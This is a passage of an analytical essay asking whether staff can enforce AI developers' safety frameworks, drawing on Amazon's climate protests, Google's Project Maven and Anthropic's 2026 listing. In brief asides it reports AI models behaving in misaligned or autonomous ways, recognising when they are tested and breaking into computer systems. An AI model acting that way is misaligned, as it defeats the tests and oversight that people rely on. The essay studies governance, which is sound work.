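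It is also doubtful that hypocrisy explains the departures. The measure of the gap mostly reflected how companies treated their own staff, and when Scheidler and colleagues entered the two kinds of responsibility separately, only the treatment of staff had a significant effect on turnover. People leave employers who neglect them, whether or not those employers also give to charity. The companies in the analysis may not have broken any promises, either. A developer that ignored its safety framework could score very low for hypocrisy on this measure if it gave its researchers excellent training and a good work–life balance.

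In *To Greener Pastures They Go*, Briscoe and his co-authors ask whether employees leave when their employer violates environmental or social norms. They expect such violations to make staff distance themselves from the company, and expect the reaction to depend on how attached staff were to it and how responsible it had been before. An AI developer's reputation for safety could weaken or strengthen that reaction. Its staff might forgive a lapse as out of character, or might feel more betrayed than people who had never expected much.

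### Amazon and the climate

Companies with sustainability policies also have employees who know the subject and are willing to object. *Adopting sustainability in the organization* (2013) warned that if managers disregard employees' conflicting ideas about sustainability, staff may reject the whole programme as illegitimate. A few years later, Amazon's employees ran one of the largest employee campaigns over sustainability.

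In late 2018, a group of Amazon employees who owned shares in the company filed a shareholder resolution asking it for a plan to address climate change. In February 2019, Amazon announced Shipment Zero, a goal of making half of its shipments carbon neutral by 2030, and said it would publish its total emissions later that year. The employees thought this was inadequate. In April they published an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board, which more than 8,000 colleagues eventually signed under their own names. They wanted firm dates for cutting emissions, less reliance on offsets, and an end to special cloud computing services that helped oil companies find and extract oil. Shareholders rejected the resolution in May.

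In September, the group announced that staff would walk out on the 20th to join a global climate strike, and more than 1,500 people pledged to take part. On the 19th, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge. Amazon promised to reach net zero emissions by 2040, which Bezos said was ten years ahead of the Paris Agreement's timetable. It also ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans and published its carbon footprint for the first time, but Bezos refused to stop working with oil companies. The employees welcomed the pledge but said it wasn't enough, and they walked out the next day.

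Amazon could not have arranged all of this in the ten days or so after the group announced the walkout. It had already invested in Rivian, which would build the vans, and before the open letter appeared it had promised to publish its emissions. Investors and customers were also asking for more. But the employees had been pressing for such a plan for nine months, and it is hard to believe the date was a coincidence. They probably influenced when Amazon acted, and perhaps how far it went, but they did not change its business with oil companies, which would have meant giving up customers.

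Amazon then warned at least two of the organisers, including Maren Costa, that they had broken its rules on speaking publicly about the company and could lose their jobs if they did it again. In January 2020, more than 350 employees deliberately broke the same rules by publishing signed comments together. Amazon did not dismiss them en masse, but in April it fired Costa and Emily Cunningham, both designers and leading members of the group, for what it described as repeated violations of internal policies. By then, the two had also criticised warehouse conditions during the pandemic and tried to bring office and warehouse staff together to discuss them.

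Tim Bray, a vice president and well-known engineer, resigned in protest at this and other dismissals, and estimated that leaving cost him more than $1m. In April 2021, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, found that the complaint of illegal retaliation had merit. Amazon settled that September, agreeing to pay Costa and Cunningham their lost wages and to notify employees of their rights, but neither returned to the company.

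The settlement took seventeen months, and given Amazon's size, the delay probably deterred staff more than managers. The settlement also might not have covered employees who had spoken only about the climate. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, which clearly include warehouse safety but probably not the effect of cloud computing on oil production. An engineer who objects that an AI model is dangerous to the public might also be unprotected.

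Amazon's staff had less bargaining power than the number of signatures suggests. The signatories were only about 1 percent of its workforce, though a larger share of its office staff. Amazon could replace most of them more easily than an AI developer could replace the people who test its models for biological risk. They still got Amazon's attention, and the group survived the dismissals. In 2025, more than 1,000 employees signed another of its letters, about the climate and social costs of Amazon's rush into AI.

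The published footprint also lets people outside Amazon debate whether the trend in its emissions is compatible with reaching net zero by 2040, without needing employees to supply the figures. Emissions rose from about 51 million tonnes in 2019 to about 68 million in 2024, although they fell relative to the company's sales.

### Standards that are easy to adopt in name only

Companies that adopt international sustainability standards on labour, human rights or the environment often change very little. Behnam and MacLean (2011), in *Where Is the Accountability in International Accountability Standards*, argue that adoption can even make things worse by giving the company a "credibility cover". Outsiders see that it has signed up and look less closely at what it does, so the standard protects the conduct it was meant to discourage.

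Behnam and MacLean theorise that some standards are easier than others to adopt in name only because of how they are structured. For example, the United Nations Global Compact asks companies to support ten broad principles and report on their own progress, while SA8000, a standard for working conditions, requires outside auditors to inspect a workplace before it can claim certification. A company that wanted approval without changing anything would presumably choose the Global Compact.

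An AI safety framework partly resembles each. It can be as specific as SA8000, naming particular tests and the safeguards that must follow, which helps employees notice a breach. But the developer writes the framework, can revise it, and can say it complies without a certificate from anyone. The assessors who began work inside AI developers in late 2026 could eventually fill the auditors' role, but most are there to study particular risks.

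This argument is theoretical, and audits don't guarantee compliance. If a factory manager knows the inspection date in advance, the inspector may see an unusually good day. Employees are there on the other days, so compliance with a weakly audited standard can still be hard to fake if they care about the standard and can complain safely.

### How the two kinds of policy compare

The table compares a safety framework at a leading AI developer with a sustainability policy at a large company in another industry. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the entries are judgements.

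| | AI safety framework | Corporate sustainability policy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can judge compliance | A minority unaided, but more if testers can explain the results | Nearly everyone for a promise about office waste; a few specialists for suppliers' emissions |
| Staff who joined because of the issue | Unknown; probably most of the safety team and a sizeable minority elsewhere | Unknown; probably few, except at companies famous for their environmental values |
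| Difficulty of replacing them | High for experienced researchers and evaluators | Ordinary for most staff |
| Value of breaking the policy | Potentially months of lead over competitors | Small for many promises; very large if the policy restricts the main product |
| Outside checks | Published frameworks and risk reports, some legal duties, a few assessors with negotiated access | Published emissions, checks by accountants, reporting laws, independent measurements |

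The first three rows suggest that an empty safety framework can drive away more employees than an empty sustainability policy. A researcher at an AI developer is more likely to notice that the company skipped a test than a typical office worker is to notice that a supplier burned more coal than it reported. She is also more likely to have chosen her job because of the issue, and to have other job offers. These differences multiply, so if AI staff were three times as likely to care, twice as likely to notice the breach and twice as likely to leave over it, a developer would lose twelve times as many people as another company of the same size.

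Outsiders can check sustainability policies more easily than AI safety frameworks. Companies can calculate their emissions from records such as fuel bills and electricity meter readings, using agreed methods, but there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. California now requires companies with revenue above $1bn that do business in the state to disclose their emissions, and the European Union has reporting rules for its largest companies, though it has narrowed them. The emissions figures are imperfect, since those for suppliers are often estimates and the accountants who check a report may say only that they found no sign of serious errors.

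Outsiders can sometimes discover an environmental deception without help from insiders. In 2013, researchers drove Volkswagen diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment attached and found that one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They published the results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed its cars to recognise official tests and pollute less during them. The engineers who knew about the fraud had kept quiet for years, but it was still discovered and cost the company more than €30bn. An outsider could not check in the same way whether a developer had finished its biology tests, because there would be nothing to measure.

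An AI developer with an empty safety framework has most to fear from its own staff, whereas the main threats to a manufacturer with an empty climate policy are regulators, investors and people who can measure its emissions. It is quite possible that employees do much more harm to the developer than to the manufacturer, but that the manufacturer suffers more harm in total.

### A costly policy can still be empty

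A company weighs what it would lose by keeping a policy empty against what it would gain by ignoring it. That gain can be far larger for AI safety frameworks than for sustainability policies, so the frameworks may be no less likely to be empty, even if companies lose more by keeping them that way.

Suppose a consumer goods company with 500 employees has promised to use recycled packaging but uses ordinary packaging instead. If 10 percent of its staff care strongly about the environment, 40 percent of those can tell that the packaging isn't recycled, and 5 percent of those leave over it, the company loses one person, at a cost of $200,000. If there is also a 50 percent chance that someone exposes the company, costing it $20m in lost sales, the empty policy has an expected cost of $10.2m. Ordinary packaging saves only $4m, so the company should keep its promise.

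The hypothetical AI developer from the earlier cost condition faced an expected cost of $100m, almost ten times as much. But if a delay would lose it customers for years, it would gain $130m by ignoring its framework. With these numbers, an empty AI framework costs much more to keep than an empty sustainability policy, but it is still the one the company would keep empty.

Sustainability policies can require companies to give up gains just as large. An oil company that promises to produce less oil is promising to shrink its main business. In 2020, BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 percent in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. A promise to slow down AI development resembles BP's target much more than a promise about packaging. Like Anthropic with its promise to pause, BP changed its policy openly instead of keeping it on paper while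 breaking it.

Comparing individual promises therefore makes more sense than comparing whole policies. One framework can contain a promise to publish a report, which costs little to keep, and a promise to stop training, which might cost billions. Employees may have enough influence to enforce the first but not nearly enough to enforce the second. The same was true at Amazon, which bought electric vans and published its emissions but kept its oil customers. Counting the promises that such a company kept would make it look better than it should, because most promises cost little to keep.

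A company can also follow a policy that nobody would punish it for ignoring. Many environmental measures, such as efficient lighting, pay for themselves. Some safety measures do too, since customers don't want a model that deletes their files. Compliance with policies like these is very weak evidence of pressure from staff.

### A study that could measure both

None of the studies described here measures both how often policies are empty and how much an empty policy harms the company that keeps it, and none compares AI developers with other companies.

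To find out how often policies are empty, researchers could collect specific promises with a date or a trigger, such as "finish these tests before release" or "buy only renewable electricity by 2025". They might take ten from each of twelve AI developers and match them with 120 sustainability promises that would be about as expensive to keep, relative to each company's revenue. People with access to internal records would then judge whether the company had kept each promise, without knowing what its employees thought of it. Promises that the company withdrew before they fell due would need their own category, because if they counted as kept, a developer could get a perfect score by withdrawing every promise it was going to break.

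Researchers could estimate what a breach costs a company by comparing employees who were in a position to see it with similar colleagues who were not, before and after it happened. If departures rose equally in both groups, the cause would probably be something else, such as a fall in the share price. Suppose 12 percent of staff leave in a normal year, and a breach raises this to 22 percent among those who could see it. Researchers would need roughly 220 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single team at an AI developer is likely to be that large, so researchers would have to combine data from several breaches. They would also need to record raises, since a company may pay people to stay.

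An experiment like Burbano's could measure how much a broken promise adds to the cost of recruiting. Researchers could show experienced engineers an audit of a real employer's promises, tell half of them about a promise it had broken, and ask them all what salary they would need to work there. Doing this for both a skipped safety test and a missed emissions target would let researchers compare the two costs in salary. The experiment would be cheap to run and wouldn't need any company's permission.

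The rest of the study would need companies' cooperation. A developer that suspected it had broken its framework would have good reason to refuse, and so would a manufacturer with a doubtful climate claim. The companies that agreed would probably be those with the least to hide, so the study would tend to underestimate how many policies are empty. A regulator could avoid this bias by requiring access to a random sample of promises at every company, much as tax authorities audit some returns at random.

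## Did the constraint weaken as the companies grew?

OpenAI and Anthropic each had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and several thousand in 2026. A company that grows this fast can hire more safety-minded people even as each of them loses influence. One credible employee can tell a regulator about a skipped test, so the chance of disclosure depends mostly on how many employees know about it and care. The harm from resignations depends on how hard the people who leave are to replace. Whether safety-minded employees win an argument about a launch probably depends more on their share of the staff.

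Suppose a company picks five employees at random to approve each launch. If 40 percent of its staff are safety-minded, 92 percent of these panels will include at least one such person, and 32 percent will have a safety-minded majority. If the share falls to 10 percent, 41 percent of panels will still include at least one safety-minded person who could witness the decision, but fewer than 1 percent will have a majority that would vote for a delay.

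A minority can sometimes persuade the rest. In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues had online groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a pictured face, then planted participants who pushed a different name. The new name tended to replace the old one once the planted participants made up about a quarter of the group. However, the real participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas an engineer with valuable shares may care a lot about a launch date.

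### Headcount and retention

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | About 190 |
| January 2023 | 375 | |
| November 2023 | About 770 | |
| Early 2024 | | About 300 |
| Autumn 2024 | About 1,700 | About 950 |
| 2025 | About 3,000 | About 1,100 |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | |
| September 2026 | | About 5,300 |

Anthropic's seven founders started the company in 2021. Its last figure is the most reliable in the table because it comes from the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 2025 figure comes from Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm. Contrary Research also relays Dario Amodei's two figures for 2024. The 2022 figure is calculated from the firm's claim that staff had grown by 471 percent since that year. Sam Altman gave OpenAI's figure for January 2023, and the later ones are estimates from press reports.

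Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, so more than four in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined since then. Those who joined after February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause, never worked under that promise. They may care about safety as much as the early staff do, but they have less reason to feel that Anthropic broke its word to them.

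Few figures exist for safety staff alone. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the group working on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI had shrunk that year from about 30 people to about 16. If he was right, the group's share of the company's staff fell from roughly 4 percent to 1 percent. He had left OpenAI in protest, and he wasn't counting people who worked on the safety of existing products, so the company would presumably give a higher number.

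SignalFire, another venture capital firm, published the best-known figures on retention. It found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

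Amodei credits Anthropic's mission for keeping its employees. He says in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* that rivals with enormous pay offers are "trying to buy something that cannot be bought". In the same article, Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University suspects that engineers also follow whichever company currently has the best model. DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic without the same reputation for safety, which gives Shamos's view some support.

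These figures cover people who joined Anthropic when it was tiny, so they can't show whether the thousands who arrived in 2025 and 2026 are equally attached to the company. High retention is also hard to interpret, since people may stay because the safety framework is substantive or because they don't mind that it isn't.

### How many of them care

Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed that summer's letter on the pace of AI were about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier labs. That would mean the labs had about 13,900 to 17,300 employees in total. She gives no method in her post, which Zvi reprints, but OpenAI's numbers are compatible with her guess. If 394 OpenAI employees signed, as the dismissed researchers say, they were just under 9 percent of the 4,500 who worked there in March, and a smaller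 share by July if the company kept hiring.

Signing is a rough measure of how safety-minded an employee is. It carried little risk, so some who signed may care only mildly about safety. Some who care a lot may not have signed because they disagreed with the request or worried about their visas.

Another rough measure is how much of its computing power the company uses for safety. Anthropic said that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. But some safety work needs many people and little computing power, so the share of staff working on safety could be well above 6 percent.

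The share of safety-minded employees can fall a long way while their number stays the same. If half of Anthropic's 950 employees in autumn 2024 were safety-minded, there were 475 of them. The same number would have been only 9 percent of the staff in September 2026. Just as many safety-minded employees could go to a regulator, but a new engineer would be much less likely to sit next to one.

Dilution also matters if the company mainly wants to look good to its staff. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of Anthropic's leaders, the company is under strong pressure to appear to follow its values because it wants to keep talented people and their loyalty. If that is right, employees who know only the current policy are probably easier to satisfy than those who remember the old promises.

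### The same ten departures at a larger company

The earlier cost condition compares what a company saves by ignoring its policy with the expected cost of departures and disclosure. The table repeats the first example and adds a company with ten times the staff. All the inputs are invented.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 500 | 5,000 |
| Safety-minded | 40%, or 200 people | 10%, or 500 people |
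| Able to detect the gap | 50% of those, or 100 | 20% of those, or 100 |
| Leave because of it | 10% of those, or 10 | 10% of those, or 10 |
| Cost of each departure | $5m | $20m |
| Expected cost of disclosure | 0.5 × $100m = $50m | 0.5 × $1bn = $500m |
| Total expected cost | $100m | $700m |
| Annual revenue | $200m | $40bn |
| Revenue at stake in a three-month delay | Up to $50m | Up to $10bn |

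The larger company has more than twice as many safety-minded employees, and its expected cost from an empty policy is seven times as high. But its revenue is 200 times as large, so that cost equals about six days of revenue, compared with half a year for the smaller company.

The larger company would lose less than the full $10bn, because its existing models would keep earning during the delay and many customers would buy the new one when it arrived. However, the empty policy would still be more profitable if the delay cost more than 7 percent of that revenue, or 14 percent if half of every dollar goes on serving customers. If executives expected the delay to lose them $2bn, 75 people would have to leave to deter them from adopting the empty policy, which is three quarters of everyone able to see the gap.

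Most of the change comes from revenue per employee, which is $400,000 at the smaller company and $8m at the larger one. If the larger company's 5,000 staff each brought in only $400,000, it would earn $2bn a year. A three-month delay would then cost at most $500m, less than the $700m cost of the empty policy. So on these numbers, a company can grow tenfold and still have reason to follow its framework, if its revenue grows no faster than its staff.

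Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its staff. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4m to $6.6m in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and thezvi puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn. A one-quarter delay would put more at stake for Anthropic than for the company in the example. Anthropic also has about $901bn of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. About half of that is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100bn a year, and Anthropic must pay much of it whether or not it uses the capacity.

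### Google since 2018

Google has the longest record of staff protest over AI, and the first protest succeeded. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later it published its AI Principles, which included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

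Google's parent company already had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than 5 percent had signed. A small share of a very large workforce can therefore win. But the concession was cheap. The contract was reportedly worth about $15m at first, compared with the parent company's revenue of about $137bn that year, although executives hoped the contract would lead to much more. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

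By 2024, protest had become riskier. That April, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people the next day. By the organisers' count, it fired about 50 in all. Google said the protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work, while the organisers said some of those fired had been bystanders. Nobody had occupied an office over Maven, so Google may have responded more harshly partly because of the occupations. But a quieter protest that year also failed. About 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking it to end its ties with military organisations. Three months later, Time magazine reported that they had received no meaningful response.

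In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and a colleague defended the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. Some employees complained on internal message boards, but no large wave of resignations followed. That spring, about 300 DeepMind staff in London reportedly sought to join a union, partly because of the change.

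In February 2026, several hundred Google employees joined OpenAI staff in publicly supporting the limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models. In April, hundreds asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified military work. Within days, Google reportedly agreed to do it.

The AI Principles governed what Google would build and sell, so the case is better evidence about its employees' bargaining power than about its safety framework. That power seems to have declined, but fewer people signed the later letters than the Maven letter, and the later contracts were worth more. Google may have become less willing to listen, or its staff may have become less united.

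### Politics, competition and the job market

Headcount alone explains little of this. Google was already enormous when its staff won in 2018. OpenAI was a small fraction of its current size when it refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, and when it removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024.

Politics also changed over the same period, in ways that make caution riskier for companies whatever their employees think. In 2018, Google could drop a Pentagon contract without much fear of retaliation. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals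 panel upheld the designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "political backlash" over its stance on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

But Anthropic kept those two limits on military use when it was already a large company and stood to lose a major customer. Outsiders can't tell how much its staff influenced the decision, and executives may have believed in the limits themselves. Either way, the decision counts against the idea that companies abandon every expensive promise as they grow.

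Competition has probably mattered more than politics for safety frameworks, since Jared Kaplan gave it as the reason when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus says that its business will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down alone. A company with 500 employees might take the same position if it faced the same rivals.

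The job market has improved for leading AI researchers but worsened for ordinary software engineers. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and ordinary software engineers there have had to worry about redundancy since. In 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TechRepublic. Losing a leading researcher therefore hurts a company more than it did in 2018, while losing a typical engineer probably hurts it less. A growing developer also hires many salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so the people whose resignations would hurt most become a smaller share of the workforce, though they don't necessarily lose bargaining power.

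### Shares that staff can sell

Employees of a private company can own valuable shares and still lack the cash to pay off a mortgage. Anthropic began to change this in 2025, when it let current and former staff with at least two years at the company sell back up to 20 percent of their shares, with a limit of $2m per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

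The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5tn. Mint reports an estimate that about 5,100 employees each had holdings worth more than $1m, based on data from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares. About 2,800 of them had more than $10m, and nearly 600 had more than $100m. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

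This wealth could eventually make it easier for employees to resign or speak up, but in November most of it was still in unsold shares. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, and most must set up a plan well in advance for any later sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

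Suppose an employee owns $10m of vested shares and sells $1m on the first day. If she then reveals that the company skipped a safety test, and the share price falls by 20 percent, she loses $1.8m on her remaining $9m. If she has sold all her vested shares a year later, the same disclosure costs her nothing on them. The listing may therefore discourage disclosure at first and encourage it later.

Employees who want to give their money away have another reason to protect the share price. Anthropic matches donations by staff hired before 17 May 2024 at three to one, on up to half of their vested shares. If the employee in the example pledged $5m of her shares and Anthropic matched them with $15m of its own, charities would receive $20m. A 20 percent fall in the share price would reduce that by $4m. People who plan to give away half their wealth are probably more likely to be safety-minded, so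 the scheme could make some of the most committed employees hesitate. Newer staff can pledge only a quarter of their vested shares, with a one-to-one match.

Money doesn't keep every employee from leaving. Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity by resigning about ten weeks before the listing, and he left the AI industry altogether, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). But sudden wealth will make departures harder to interpret, because a researcher with $100m may leave just to do something else.

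The listing gives employees little formal control. The seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so four of them can decide. Staff hold a special class of shares that carries votes on certain other questions, roughly in proportion to what they have pledged to charity, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust that elects most of the board, according to thezvi. That power could matter in a crisis, but only if the employees and the founders agree.

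### New duties to investors

Going public may help employees who know that a safety framework is empty, because a listed company makes many statements to investors and misleading them can be illegal. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company may not retaliate against an employee who reasonably suspects shareholder fraud and reports it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Unlike the protections in California's AI law, this covers staff in any job. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when its penalties exceed $1m, though this scheme already covered private companies.

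Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for biological risk before release. An engineer who runs the training clusters learns that the last model shipped with half the tests unfinished. She can now report that the company may have misled investors, as well as that it broke a promise to the public. She would still have to show that she reasonably believed the statement was of a kind that matters to investors, and the act wouldn't protect her if she went to a journalist.

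Lawyers can make such reports harder by disclosing many risks. Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages of its prospectus. It told investors that its models had already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and that a model's awareness of being tested significantly limits the company's ability to assess the model's safety. An employee would struggle to argue that investors expected perfect safeguards, but she would have a much better case if a specific claim was false.

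In its prospectus, Anthropic lists failure to keep key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warns that someone might pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and acknowledges that concern about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization". These warnings are weak evidence that executives fear a walkout over safety, because almost every company that goes public warns that it may lose important people.

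Disclosure could be much more expensive for a listed company. If news of a skipped test cut the value of a $1.5tn company by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $15bn, compared with the $1bn in the worked example. The company doesn't pay that sum, and the price may recover, but executives own shares and shareholders can sue. But investors also dislike slow growth. When Anthropic reported that quarterly revenue had risen by 45 percent, less than before, prediction-market estimates of its value fell by about 4 percent, according to thezvi. An executive who expects investors to punish both a scandal and a delay may skip a test if the news seems unlikely to come out.

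The rules on share sales could make more employees aware of a gap between safety policy and practice. Because staff fix their sales in advance, executives can tell them about sensitive matters with less risk of insider trading, according to Mint. But news about an unreleased model can now move the share price, so the company has a stronger reason to stop staff from discussing it with outsiders.

### When AI does the research

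According to Mint, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic also says in the prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

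Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers for an internal study in 2025, and several worried that their work would make their own jobs unnecessary. If they are right, their resignations will eventually do the company little harm.

In the meantime, automation may make a few employees harder to replace, so their resignations would hurt the company more, but it may also reduce the risk of leaks. Suppose a team of 20 evaluators shrinks to four, who each supervise AI agents that run the tests. If two of the four leave, the company loses half of the people who know whether the agents' results make sense. But only four employees, instead of 20, would know that a test was incomplete, and it would be easier to identify which of them had leaked it.

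Safety testing may also become harder for people to check. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour by its models could undermine safety research, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. Employees need to know whether the tests worked to judge whether the company has followed its framework.

Anyone who expects to lose bargaining power has a reason to use it soon. This may partly explain why 13 people signed the open letter on AI risk in 2024 and 1,386 signed the one in 2026. But by 2026 the companies also employed more people, their models had broken into real computer systems, and the later letter was safer to sign.

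More dissent doesn't necessarily mean employees have become more powerful. In Gehlbach's model, people are more likely to organise when leaving is a poor alternative. That applies to an employee who must wait until spring to sell her shares, or who thinks no rival is safer. The firings at OpenAI may also make the next protest smaller. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, warned staff at AI companies after the firings that "you can be fired any moment", in a post that Zvi reprints.
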